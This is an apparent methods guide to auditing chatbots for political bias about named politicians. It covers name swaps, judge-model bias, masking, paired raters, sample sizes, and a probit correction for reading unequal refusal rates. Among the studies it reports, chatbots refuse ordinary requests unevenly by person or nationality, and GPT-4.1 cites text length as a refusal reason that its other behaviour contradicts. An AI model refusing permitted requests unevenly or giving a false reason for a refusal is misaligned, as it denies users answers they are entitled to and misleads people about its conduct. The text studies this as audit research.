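Suppose a ten-sentence biography of Senator A has four favorable sentences and six neutral ones, for a tone of 0.4. Senator B's has four favorable sentences, three neutral ones and three unfavorable ones about a real ethics reprimand, for a tone of 0.1 and a gap of 0.3. If the auditor's rule allows two unfavorable sentences for a reprimand, the expected tone for Senator B is (4 − 2) / 10 = 0.2. The reprimand therefore warrants a difference of 0.2, and the remaining 0.1 needs another explanation. The auditor should also compare the wording, because "the disgraced senator" is a harsher way to describe the same event than "the committee reprimanded the senator."

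### A survey of models about world leaders

Asking a model for a rating avoids the need to judge prose. Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, adapted 39 questions from public opinion surveys, such as whether the respondent approves of a leader's handling of the economy or thinks the leader can get things done. They put the questions to eight models in English and Mandarin about the leaders of 197 countries. The models answered on a four-point scale, which the researchers converted to a range from −1 to +1:

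score = (answer − 2.5) / 1.5

They then averaged the scores separately for democratic and authoritarian leaders, using an established classification of regimes. Each gap in the table is the democratic average minus the authoritarian average, calculated before rounding.

| Model | English: authoritarian | English: democratic | English gap | Mandarin: authoritarian | Mandarin: democratic | Mandarin gap |
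|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | 0.19 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
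| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

In English, every model rated democratic leaders more favorably, by 0.2 to 0.4 points on the original four-point scale. One of the questions was whether thinking about the leader evokes fear, and a leader who jails opponents might reasonably score worse on it, so the gap is not evidence of unfair treatment.

The comparison between languages is more revealing because a leader's record is the same in English and Mandarin. All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin, and the gap narrowed for six of them but widened slightly for Gemini and Grok. Ministral's scores rose for both kinds of leader, which may partly reflect a different use of the scale in Mandarin, but its gap also shrank from 0.19 to 0.04. The researchers asked each question only once per leader, model and language. They give less weight to the results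 for Claude and Grok because those models often failed to give a usable answer.

### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that scores prose, using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, analysis and humor. Both prompts in a pair are the same kind of request, written from opposing political perspectives. For example, one might be for arguments supporting Democratic healthcare policies and the other for arguments supporting Republican ones.

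Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the answers for even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing perspectives and refusals. Even-handedness means that both answers engage with the request in similar depth and with similarly strong evidence. The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4 Maverick. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35 percent (corrected by Anthropic from 28), Grok 4 in 34 percent and Llama 4 in 31 percent.

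Anthropic used its own model to judge its models against competitors, though two competitors scored slightly higher. It ran the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts, but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic says these prompts can noticeably affect even-handedness, so small differences in the ranking mean little.

To check the judge, Anthropic had other models score some of the same answers. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92 percent of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94 percent. Human raters in a similar evaluation agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. These figures show that the models are consistent, but consistent judges can share a mistake. High agreement is also easy to reach when most pairs pass. If two judges each passed 90 percent of pairs at random, they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82 percent of them. A common correction, Cohen's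 kappa, measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With those pass rates, 92 percent agreement gives a κ of (0.92 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.56, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives the model 98.3 percent for even-handedness on the same test without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. If the score is the share of pairs that pass, about 23 of the 1,350 pairs failed, down from 69. The improvement came from requests for humorous stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user.

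Scores from different system cards are not strictly comparable. Anthropic reports in the Claude Sonnet 5 card that a small change in how it graded answers in unusual formats slightly altered earlier models' results.

An auditor could swap people instead of viewpoints by keeping the types of task and replacing the policy with a name. For each pair of senators, the chatbot would get the prompt "Write a persuasive essay for re-electing Senator ____" once with each name. The judge would need a short factual record of each senator. Without one, it might mark down an essay for weak evidence when the senator has fewer achievements.

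The scoring would need two further changes. An even-handedness score counts failed pairs but doesn't show which side got the worse answer, so the judge has to record that too. Otherwise, 23 failures split between the parties would look the same as 23 failures against Republicans. The rate of opposing perspectives has a similar weakness. A chatbot that adds caveats to 46 percent of answers might add them equally often for both parties, or to 92 percent of answers about one party's senators and none about the other's. The auditor should calculate the rate for each senator and subtract one from the other.

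Anthropic also treats more acknowledgment of opposing views as better, and reports that it increased substantially from Claude Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. This standard makes sense for arguments about policy, but in a speech for a senator's retirement party, a paragraph of critics' views would be a fault, even if every senator's speech had one.

### OpenAI's slants and axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that scores one answer at a time. It has about 500 prompts on 100 topics, with five prompts per topic written from different slants (liberal charged, liberal neutral, neutral, conservative neutral and conservative charged). On immigration, the neutral prompt is a question about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged prompts include complaints about "racist border militarization" or an invasion.

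GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers, scored each response from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased) on five types of bias. The highest scores among the older models were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and OpenAI says the GPT-5 models showed about 30 percent less bias. Even the reference answers, which OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity, did not score zero. OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics.

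Charged liberal prompts affected the models more than charged conservative ones. This could mean that the models are more willing to agree with liberals, or that the liberal prompts were more extreme. OpenAI worded the prompts for the two sides differently, and it is hard to show that two different insults are equally strong.

A name swap avoids this problem because the words stay the same. The five slants would become five attitudes toward a senator:

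- "Why is Senator ____ such a disgrace?"
- "What do critics dislike about Senator ____?"
- "What has Senator ____ done in office?"
- "What do supporters like about Senator ____?"
- "Why won't the media admit that Senator ____ is a hero?"

The axes would need only small changes:

| OpenAI's axis | What the judge would look for in an answer about a senator |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user for liking or disliking the senator |
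| User escalation | Repeating and strengthening the user's insult or praise |
| Personal political expression | Presenting an opinion of the senator as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out the main achievements or the main criticisms |
| Political refusals | Declining to answer without a good reason |

Suppose the escalation score rises from 0.05 for the neutral question to 0.25 when the user calls a Democratic senator a disgrace, but only to 0.10 when the user says the same about a comparable Republican. The chatbot then joins in the attack on the Democrat more than the attack on the Republican. Asymmetric coverage is harder to score, because the judge again needs to know what each senator has done.

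### How a judge adds its own bias

Both companies rely on judge models, which can favor one side themselves. Let s be the score that a fair judge would give an answer, b the judge's general leniency, and c(p) whatever the judge adds because the politician belongs to party p. The judge's score is s + b + c(p), so for politicians a and b the measured gap is

(s(a) − s(b)) + c(party of a) − c(party of b)

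A judge's general leniency cancels out of the gap between two scores, but a preference for one party still affects the gap in cross-party pairs. This preference doesn't show up in same-party pairs because c(p) is the same for both senators. A judge that favors one party can therefore produce a cross-party gap with no matching gap in the benchmark, just as a chatbot that favors one party would.

Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found this kind of effect in older models from OpenAI and Meta. The models read 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos and labeled each one's stance as positive, negative or neutral. Each statement appeared both without a party name and with each of four party names. Adding the Green Party's name made a "positive" label 13.9 percentage points more likely, and adding the far-right Freedom Party's made a "negative"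 label 17.2 points more likely. The names of the center-left and center-right parties also shifted the labels. Human coders in an earlier experiment had reacted only to the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party.

Some use of party labels is sensible, because knowing the party helps a reader guess what a vague sentence like "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" means. But a judge that fills in the meaning this way would give different scores to identical sentences about two senators, and the auditor would wrongly blame the chatbot for the difference.

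Specialized software for scoring emotion has the same weakness. *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models* (2024) reports political bias in a model trained on texts labeled by expert annotators. The study's most likely explanation is that annotators rated texts about politicians partly by their own politics, and the model learned to associate those ratings with the politicians' names.

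Bias can also come from features unrelated to party. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) cites earlier work that identified length as a dominant distortion in judge models' scores. If one party's senators have longer records and so get longer answers, scores from a judge that rewards length will make the chatbot appear to treat that party better.

An auditor can test a judge directly with another name swap. The auditor takes a speech of praise that mentions no specific record, inserts a Democrat's name and then a Republican's, and has the judge score both versions. Any consistent difference in the scores comes from the judge, since only the name has changed.

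### Several judges and both orders

Using judges from several developers reduces the risk that one company's model decides the result, and it lets an auditor avoid having a model score its own answers. Abboud and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as their main judge and tested no Anthropic models. Their second judge, the Chinese model GLM-4.7, gave the tested models average scores 1.5 to 2.2 points higher than Claude did on the 15-point total for countries in tension or conflict, but ranked the models almost identically. The two judges led to the same conclusion in 19 of 21 comparisons. Because one judge can score this much higher than another, the same judges must score both answers in a pair.

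Disagreements between judges can also show that the instructions are unclear. An appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite but evasive, or in which both were helpful but one was much more persuasive, while Claude, as a judge, marked such pairs as failures. The rubric for an audit of answers about senators should therefore specify whether a difference in persuasiveness counts.

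Adding more judges doesn't remove a bias they all share. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges, from the companies behind Grok, GPT and Claude, chosen for their different political leanings. On a scale where positive scores meant left-leaning, they gave a clearly left-leaning answer an average of 50.1, a clearly right-leaning one −62.3, and a balanced one 15.5. All three scored the balanced answer about the same, so averaging did not bring its score to zero. There was only one balanced answer, though, and it may really have leaned slightly left. A name-swap audit would cancel out a constant shift like this, but not a shared preference for one party's politicians.

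Judges that read two answers together may also favor one because of its place in the order. An auditor who always put the answer about the Democrat first could mistake this effect for party bias. Scoring each pair twice, with the order reversed, corrects for it. If the true difference between the answers is g and being read first adds o, the two measured differences are g + o and g − o, which average to g. Abboud and colleagues scored every pair in both orders. Claude gave the same total in both only 44 percent of the time, and the totals differed by an average of 0.83 points. Scoring the answers separately, as OpenAI does, avoids the problem but makes small differences harder to notice.

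### Masking the names

Another remedy is to hide the politician's identity from the judge by replacing the name with "Senator X". A neutral label is better than an invented name, since Elbouanani and colleagues found that invented names had their own associations.

Replacing the name is often not enough to hide whom or what an answer is about. When Abboud and colleagues replaced only the countries' names, GLM-4.7 could still identify both countries in 45 percent of the pairs involving active conflicts. After they also replaced capitals, leaders, nationalities and characteristic places, the share fell to 10 percent. Their scenarios were hypothetical and set in places with names like Eastville, so the answers contained few other clues.

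A senator's biography is much harder to mask. A description of a former astronaut who represents Arizona still identifies Mark Kelly after the auditor removes his name. Even when the judge can't identify the senator, a vote to repeal the Affordable Care Act is enough to suggest a Republican, and a biased judge can act on that. To test the masking, the auditor should have the judge guess each senator's party. If the sample has equal numbers from both parties, a judge that is right about half the time is probably guessing, but one that is right 90 percent of the time can still favor a party despite the masking.

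Removing every clue would also remove the facts that the judge needs, because nobody can check whether "Senator X" wrote a particular law. The auditor can give the full text to a fact-checker and the masked text to a judge of tone and effort. Masking will work best for jokes, generic speeches and corrected press releases.

Abboud and colleagues' results show why masking is worthwhile even when it seems to change little. Hiding the countries lowered Claude's scores by 0.25 points for real countries in tension or conflict and by 0.05 for fictional ones, small differences on a 15-point scale. When Claude named a favored country both with and without masking, it named the same one in 92 percent of pairs. For 11 of 24 countries, however, the share of pairs favoring that country moved closer to half, falling from 78 to 50 percent for Israel and from 79 to 54 percent for the United States. The share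 changed much less for other countries, such as Ukraine, where it fell from 82 to 72 percent. Shifts like those for Israel and the United States would matter in an audit of political parties, where the main question is which side benefits. The researchers could not tell whether Claude had been prejudiced or had legitimately used knowledge that the masking removed.

### Raters from both parties

Human raters provide a check that doesn't depend on another model. In the country study, two master's students scored 50 pairs without seeing the judges' scores. Their agreement with each other was 0.75, measured by a version of κ that counts near misses as partial agreement, and Claude's agreement with them was 0.50. Half of the pairs were those on which the two judge models disagreed most. On the other half, which was chosen at random, Claude's agreement with the students was 0.69, and the students'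 agreement with each other was 0.81.

Judges can do worse when detecting political slant. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers from the researchers' lab rated how far 100 answers leaned left or right. The researchers had deliberately chosen answers on which their three judge models agreed least. The volunteers' average ratings had a correlation of 0.626 with those of the judges, so the judges' scores accounted for about 39 percent of the variation in the human ones.

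An audit of senators needs equal numbers of Democratic and Republican raters scoring the same masked answers, because two students or three colleagues can't represent both sides of a partisan dispute. It should report the two groups' scores separately, since averaging them would hide disagreement between the groups.

Suppose the warmth gap, Democrats' average minus Republicans', is 0.10 from Democratic raters' scores, 0.30 from Republican raters' scores and 0.12 from the judge model's scores. Both groups of raters find the chatbot warmer toward Democrats, so the direction is fairly secure, but the judge's estimate of the size is close to the Democratic raters'. If the Democratic raters had instead found a gap of −0.10, the two groups would disagree about which party the chatbot favored. The judge's 0.12 would support the Republican raters on direction but could not settle the dispute, and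 the auditor should publish all three figures.

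## Refusals and the problem of thresholds

A rater can't judge the warmth of a speech that the chatbot declined to write. Suppose a chatbot writes all 100 speeches requested for a Democratic senator but only 60 of 100 for a Republican, and every speech it writes scores 0.6 for warmth. The warmth gap is zero if the auditor drops the refusals. Scoring each refusal as 0 lowers the Republican's average to 0.36, and the resulting gap of 0.24 looks like a colder tone. Reporting the warmth gap of zero and the refusal gap of 40 percentage points separately is clearer.

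Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, show that automatic measures of bias can miss unequal refusals. They gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans. Only Llama 3.1 refused, and in one set of prompts it refused 43 of 60 requests about North Koreans but only 20 of 60 about Americans. The researchers ran the refusals through seven automatic measures of bias, four of them judge models, and none identified the difference. One judge had flagged answers about North Koreans 4.96 times as often as answers about Americans. Adding the refusals lowered that ratio to 3.78, because the judge did not flag polite refusals as biased. A list of offensive words seemed to detect the gap, but only because it included "can", which the software found in "I can't".

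Scoring refusals as midpoint answers can also distort results. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how closely models' answers followed the user's position. On climate change, the slope for Google's Gemma was 0.20 among genuine answers but 0.69 when every refusal counted as a 5, the midpoint. Gemma's refusals went to skeptical users, so the midpoint scores made its answers seem to follow users' positions more closely than they did.

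Refusals are easy to miscount. In their second set of prompts, Kashif and colleagues found that a simple search for "can't" missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because Llama had used a curly apostrophe instead of a straight one. Fixing this raised the ratio of North Korean to American refusals from 1.15 to 1.76. They also recommend a third category for answers that open with a disclaimer and then do the task. In the first set, these answers were more common for Americans, while the other group got more refusals.

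### Equal averages, different refusal rates

An accurately measured refusal gap can still mislead, because a refusal is a yes-or-no decision. This argument comes from research on hiring, where, as Neumark recounts, Heckman and Siegelman imagined a nearly ideal résumé experiment. The Black and white applicants have identical résumés, employers believe the two groups are equal on average in the qualities the résumés leave out, and no employer penalizes either group. But employers believe white applicants vary more in those unseen qualities.

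An employer calls applicants who seem likely to meet some standard. If the résumés are weak, an applicant needs unusually good unseen qualities to meet it. More white applicants have them, because that group varies more, so white applicants get more callbacks. If the résumés are strong, only unusually bad unseen qualities would rule an applicant out. More white applicants have those too, so Black applicants get more callbacks. The researcher unknowingly determines which group will seem to face discrimination by choosing the quality of the résumés. Researchers seldom know how their résumés compare with the ones employers usually get, so they can't tell which group their choice favors.

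Heckman and Siegelman wrote about employers, but their argument can be adapted to refusals. Suppose a chatbot refuses whenever the perceived risk of a request, meaning whatever makes the model more likely to refuse, exceeds a threshold. On an arbitrary scale, perceived risk follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 for both Senator A and Senator B, but the standard deviation is 1 for A and 2 for B.

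| Threshold | Refusals for A | Refusals for B | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 30.9% | +15.0 points |
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| −1 | 84.1% | 69.1% | −15.0 points |

Lowering the threshold has the same effect as adding risk to every request. A threshold of 1 therefore represents a fairly harmless template, like a birthday greeting, and −1 represents a hostile one, like a string of insults. The chatbot applies the same rule to both senators and penalizes neither. Yet an auditor who tested only greetings would report bias against B, and one who tested only insults would report bias against A.

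The chatbot still refuses requests for a birthday greeting for Senator B about twice as often. But one kind of request is not enough to conclude that it penalizes B, or B's party, in general.

### Why the spread might differ

One likely reason is how much information the model has about each person. For a famous senator, one wording of a joke request may bring up a scandal and another a pet dog, so perceived risk varies a lot between templates. For an obscure senator, every wording may bring up the same few bland facts. Obscurity could also increase variation, since a model with little information may fill in details that differ from one repeat to the next. Matching senators on prominence should reduce either effect.

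Perceived risk can also vary more across one party's senators than the other's, even if the two parties have the same average. This would happen if one party had both the most controversial senators and the blandest. Rozado's finding that models' tone varied more for right-of-center figures suggests that this could happen, though tone is not the same as risk. Same-party pairs don't fully solve the problem, because they show how much refusal rates differ between individual senators but not whether one party's senators are more varied as a group.

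### Neumark's correction

Neumark found a way to separate a penalty from a difference in spread. It starts with the probability of a callback for each group:

Pr(callback, white) = Φ(βX − c)

Pr(callback, Black) = Φ((βX + γ − c) / σ)

X is the quality of the résumé, β is how much that quality counts, and c is the employer's threshold. As before, γ is the penalty for Black applicants. σ is the spread of Black applicants' unseen qualities divided by the spread of white applicants' unseen qualities. The function Φ uses the bell curve to turn a number into a probability, so Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(1) is 84.1 percent. This is called a probit model, and a heteroskedastic probit is a version that lets the spread differ between groups.

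If all the résumés are equally good, the researcher observes only two callback rates and can't tell whether γ or σ made them differ. Neumark solves this by varying the résumés' quality. A better résumé helps less when more depends on unseen qualities, so the slope for quality is β for white applicants and β/σ for Black applicants. Dividing the first slope by the second gives σ, and the researcher can then solve for γ.

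Neumark applied the method to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which a better résumé had raised callbacks much less for Black-sounding names. Employers may give Black applicants less credit for their skills, but Neumark's explanation is that Black applicants' unseen qualities vary more, by an estimated 15 to 37 percent depending on the sample and the other variables in the model. Because the résumés were probably weak by employers' standards, this extra variation would have helped Black applicants and hidden some of the discrimination. Adjusting for it raised the estimated penalty from 3.0 percentage points to between 5.4 and 8.6. However, the standard errors were about 4 points, and none of the estimated differences in variation was statistically significant.

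### Grading templates from harmless to hostile

In a chatbot audit, the hostility of the template can take the place of résumé quality. The auditor could use a series of requests like these:

1. "Write a birthday greeting for Senator ____."
2. "Write a comedy sketch making fun of Senator ____."
3. "Write a list of cruel insults about Senator ____."

Raters should grade the templates with the name left blank and before the auditor collects any answers. Otherwise, their feelings about a senator, or the refusals themselves, could affect the grades. Several templates at each level are better than one, because a single template might touch on something specific to one senator.

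If h is the hostility level, the equations become

Pr(refusal, A) = Φ(bh − c)

Pr(refusal, B) = Φ((bh + g − c) / s)

Here b is how much each level of hostility adds to perceived risk, c is the chatbot's threshold, and s is B's spread relative to A's. The penalty g is the extra risk that the chatbot attaches to B, so a positive g means more refusals. Suppose the true values are b = 1, c = 2, s = 2 and g = 0.4. The table shows the resulting refusal rates, with the input to Φ for each rate in brackets.

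| Level | Refusals for A | Refusals for B | B's number × 2 | Minus A's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% (−1.0) | 38.2% (−0.3) | −0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50.0% (0.0) | 57.9% (0.2) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 84.1% (1.0) | 75.8% (0.7) | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The number in brackets rises by 1 per level for A and by 0.5 for B, so the ratio of spreads is 1 / 0.5 = 2. Multiplying B's numbers by 2 puts both senators on the same scale, where the difference at every level is 0.4, the penalty. An auditor who compared raw refusal rates for only the cruel insults would find fewer refusals for B and conclude that the chatbot protected A, although it actually penalizes B.

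Auditors can also use a shortcut to find the direction of the penalty, which is to check B's refusal rate at the level where the chatbot refuses half the requests about A. If A and B differed only in spread, B's rate there would also be 50 percent. If B's rate is higher, then under the model there is a penalty on B, whatever the spread.

Current models may not refuse often enough for either method. On the even-handedness test in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, refusal rates ranged from 1 percent for GPT-5.5 to 10 percent for Grok 4.3. If 1 percent of the 9,000 answers in the senator audit were refusals, the auditor would have 90 refusals spread over 90 places, too few to estimate a slope for each senator. In Neumark's simulations, the estimates became much less precise when nearly everybody or nearly nobody got hired. The auditor would have to include some quite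 hostile templates and pool the senators by party. The right levels of hostility will vary between chatbots. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power and found average refusal rates from 1.3 to 35.2 percent.

### Does hostility count equally for both senators?

The correction works only if b is the same for A and B, meaning that an extra level of hostility adds the same perceived risk for both senators. This could easily be false. A chatbot might treat insults as riskier when the target is a woman, or when somebody has recently attacked the senator. The slopes would then differ because of how the chatbot responds to hostility, and the correction would wrongly attribute the difference to spread.

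If the three thresholds in the first table represent three levels of hostility, B's refusal rates rise half as steeply as A's on the probit scale. This could happen because B's spread is twice as wide as A's, or because the spreads are equal and the chatbot is half as sensitive to hostility toward B. Only in the first case does the chatbot apply the same rule to both senators. Data on hostility alone can't distinguish the two cases, however much is collected.

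The auditor could test whether only the spread differs by varying a second graded feature, such as how public the text will be, from a private note to a post on the eve of an election. If so, the ratio of A's slope to B's should be the same for both features. Slopes of 1.0 and 0.5 for hostility and 0.6 and 0.3 for publicity would be consistent with this, since both pairs give a ratio of 2. If the publicity slopes were both 0.6, their ratio would be 1, and at least one feature would have to count differently for the two senators. Neumark suggests that researchers who find such a conflict can rely on the features that agree. Matching ratios don't prove that only the spread differs, since a chatbot could be half as sensitive to every feature when the request is about B.

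Neumark also simulated what happens when the assumption fails. In the case he examined, where the employer's threshold was exactly at the average of the unseen qualities, the method still found no penalty when there was none, and it overstated a real penalty without reversing its sign. But Neumark says the consequences are less clear when the threshold is elsewhere, and an auditor has no reason to expect a chatbot's threshold to be at the average.

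According to Neumark, the effect of spread is largely an artifact of giving every applicant similar qualifications, when real applicants vary widely. An auditor with a sample of real user requests could avoid some of these difficulties by using each type of template as often as that type of request appears in the sample, then reporting the average refusal gap. That figure would measure the gap users experience without any assumption about slopes, but it would not show whether a penalty or a difference in spread caused it.

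### Ten discrimination studies re-examined

Neumark and Rich, in *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, applied the correction to ten experiments that had varied applicants' qualifications, six on jobs and four on rental housing. All 13 estimates from the job studies showed discrimination before the correction, but only six did afterwards. The housing results all still showed discrimination.

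The table gives some of their estimates as percentage-point differences in the rate of positive responses. A negative number means the first group named got positive responses less often.

| Comparison | Before | After | Ratio of spreads | Discrimination still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs: Turkish vs. native, Belgium | −8.2 | +4.4 | 0.49 | No |
| Jobs: Middle Eastern vs. native, Sweden | −9.5 | −10.2 | 1.03 | Yes |
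| Jobs: Malay vs. Chinese, Malaysia | −15.2 | +24.4 | 0.11 | No, reversed |
| Jobs: Pakistani vs. native, Canada | −7.3 | −7.6 | 0.97 | No |
| Jobs: Black vs. white names, US | −3.0 | −7.0 | 1.26 | At the 10% level |
| Housing: Moroccan vs. Spanish names, Spain | −13.3 | −13.6 | 0.91 | Yes |
| Housing: Black vs. white names, US | −9.0 | −9.2 | 1.08 | Yes |

The Belgian result is a clear example of the threshold problem. The résumés seem to have been weak, and the estimated spread of unseen qualities was only half as wide for Turkish applicants, so fewer of them could make up for a weak résumé with unseen strengths.

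Losing significance doesn't always mean that discrimination disappeared. The Pakistani estimate barely moved, but its standard error grew from 0.9 to 7.8 points because the more flexible model is much less precise. The Malaysian result is suspect because its ratio of 0.11 means that employers considered Chinese applicants' unseen qualities about nine times as variable as Malays', which is hard to believe. The data still passed the test of equal slope ratios, so passing that test isn't enough reason for an auditor to accept an absurd ratio.

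Neumark and Rich suggest that housing results were more stable because landlords care mostly about ability to pay, which they can judge quite well from an application. Employers have to guess at much more. By the same reasoning, spread should matter less when a chatbot summarizes a press release supplied in the prompt than when it draws on its training data to write a satirical sketch about a senator.

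### Refusal audits of named politicians

Some chatbots have refused to discuss particular politicians at all. *The silence of the LLMs* (Urman and Makhortykh, 2025) compared chatbots' responses to questions about Vladimir Putin's government, the Russian opposition, and US and Ukrainian politicians, in Russian, Ukrainian and English. Google's Bard consistently refused questions about Putin in Russian, even when Google Search had the answers. This finding is now historical, since Bard has become Gemini. However, a later check found that Gemini restricted more political information than Google had officially confirmed. A difference in spread is a poor explanation for refusals as consistent as Bard's. A rule that blocks a name, like Alexa's overrides, would produce the same high refusal rate for every template, from harmless to hostile.

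Less consistent refusals can disappear from the results. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to estimate the favorability of candidates in the 2024 US election. Claude 3 Haiku, now an old model, often declined for Kamala Harris. The study's charts can't show a difference in willingness to answer because they leave out any model whose answers the researchers couldn't convert into percentages.

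The largest of these audits, *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025), gave 14 models the prompt "Tell me about ____" for 2,371 political figures from around the world, in up to six languages. Of 156,486 answers, 3.3 percent were refusals. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China, and two Russian models when asked about people born in Russia. Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

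When a request is as harmless as "Tell me about ____", most figures fall below the refusal threshold, so a group whose perceived risk varies more will be refused more often. Noels and colleagues point out that figures born in one region can include both government officials and opponents of the regime. For a Chinese model, requests about officials might be safe and requests about dissidents very risky. Chinese figures would then have a wide spread and a high refusal rate even if the model did not penalize them for being Chinese. Templates at several levels of hostility would help to test this. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) comes closer to testing it by swapping the country in otherwise identical political requests. Chinese-developed models responded substantially differently when the country was China. The wording of the requests can't explain that result, but a difference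 in spread still could.

Noels and colleagues also sorted refusals by form, which helps to identify their source. An error message or the same stock reply to many different prompts suggests a filter outside the model, while a refusal in varied wording probably comes from the model itself. Some apparent refusals had nothing to do with risk. When Gemini replied that there were two prominent people named Michael Collins, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, the judge model counted the reply as a refusal. In other cases, models replied that they didn't know the person. In an audit of senators, answers like these would make a chatbot look biased against whichever party had more members who were obscure or had common names.

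The stated reason for a refusal is also worth recording, though it may not be the real one. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, had models repeat Wikipedia articles every two weeks. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of 166 refusals cited the length of the text, yet the model repeated many longer articles. When the researchers shortened the articles, it repeated some but refused others again, still citing length. An auditor who asked for a summary of each senator's Wikipedia page could run into the same problem, and should give the chatbot excerpts of equal length before attributing the refusals to party.

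## How many pairs, prompts and repeats are needed

In February 2023 a Twitter user asked ChatGPT to "write a poem about the positive attributes of Trump", and ChatGPT declined, but it wrote one about Joe Biden when the user asked. The tweet got 29 million views, according to Semafor's *ChatGPT’s creators can’t figure out why it won’t talk about Trump*, and OpenAI's researchers could not explain the refusal. Semafor's sources said that OpenAI had never made a rule about Trump or trained the model to avoid him. People rating answers during training may have marked down inflammatory ones, and because so much online text about Trump is inflammatory, the model may have learned to avoid him as well.

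Brookings got a refusal to a similar request about Trump in mid-April and a poem in early May. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, but two results aren't enough to show that it did. If ChatGPT had refused half of all such requests throughout the spring, someone who asked once in April and once in May would still have had a 25 percent chance of getting a refusal and then a poem. Brookings's request was also worded differently from the original, since it asked for a poem about each president without mentioning positive attributes.

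Getting the same response a few times in a row is weak evidence that a chatbot always responds that way. Brookings entered each of its political statements three times, and those listed in its tables got the same answer each time. But a chatbot that refuses a request 37 percent of the time will refuse three times in a row in about one test out of 20 (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

### Chance, wording and changes in the service

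*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a guide to auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, separates several reasons why answers vary, because each has a different remedy. Repeating a prompt averages out chance, but even a hundred repeats don't show how a different wording would affect the answers, so the auditor also needs several versions of the request. Changes in the service are the easiest to miss because they look like random noise in data collected over a short period, and the auditor has to test for them by date.

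Wording can change a model's answers even when the meaning stays the same. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) tested whether models made the same ethical decisions when a prompt was rephrased in a logically equivalent way. The researchers collected 30 answers for each combination of model, scenario and wording, enough for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.30 on their scale of instability. They found an average of 0.52.

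In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) had each of five chatbot set-ups score 40 actions by the last four presidential administrations twice a day for 30 days, from September 13 to October 12, 2026. The set-ups were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort. They produced 12,000 scores, each rating an action's long-term effect on the United States from −5 to +5.

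The two runs on each day used identical prompts in new chats, so the differences between them show how much the answers vary by chance. A typical score changed by 0.27 to 0.55 points, depending on the chatbot. Vasilyev also shuffled the list of actions from one day to the next, and the average difference grew by another 0.08 to 0.20 points. The new order is the most likely reason, because one more day of news should hardly change a judgment about something a president did years ago, but this is an inference because the order and the date always changed together. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral's.

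Mistral's scores moved further because the company replaced the service during the study, switching Vasilyev's account to a new version of the interface on September 27. After the switch, the average size of Mistral's scores, ignoring sign, fell from 3.20 to 2.50, and its stated confidence fell by about one point out of five.

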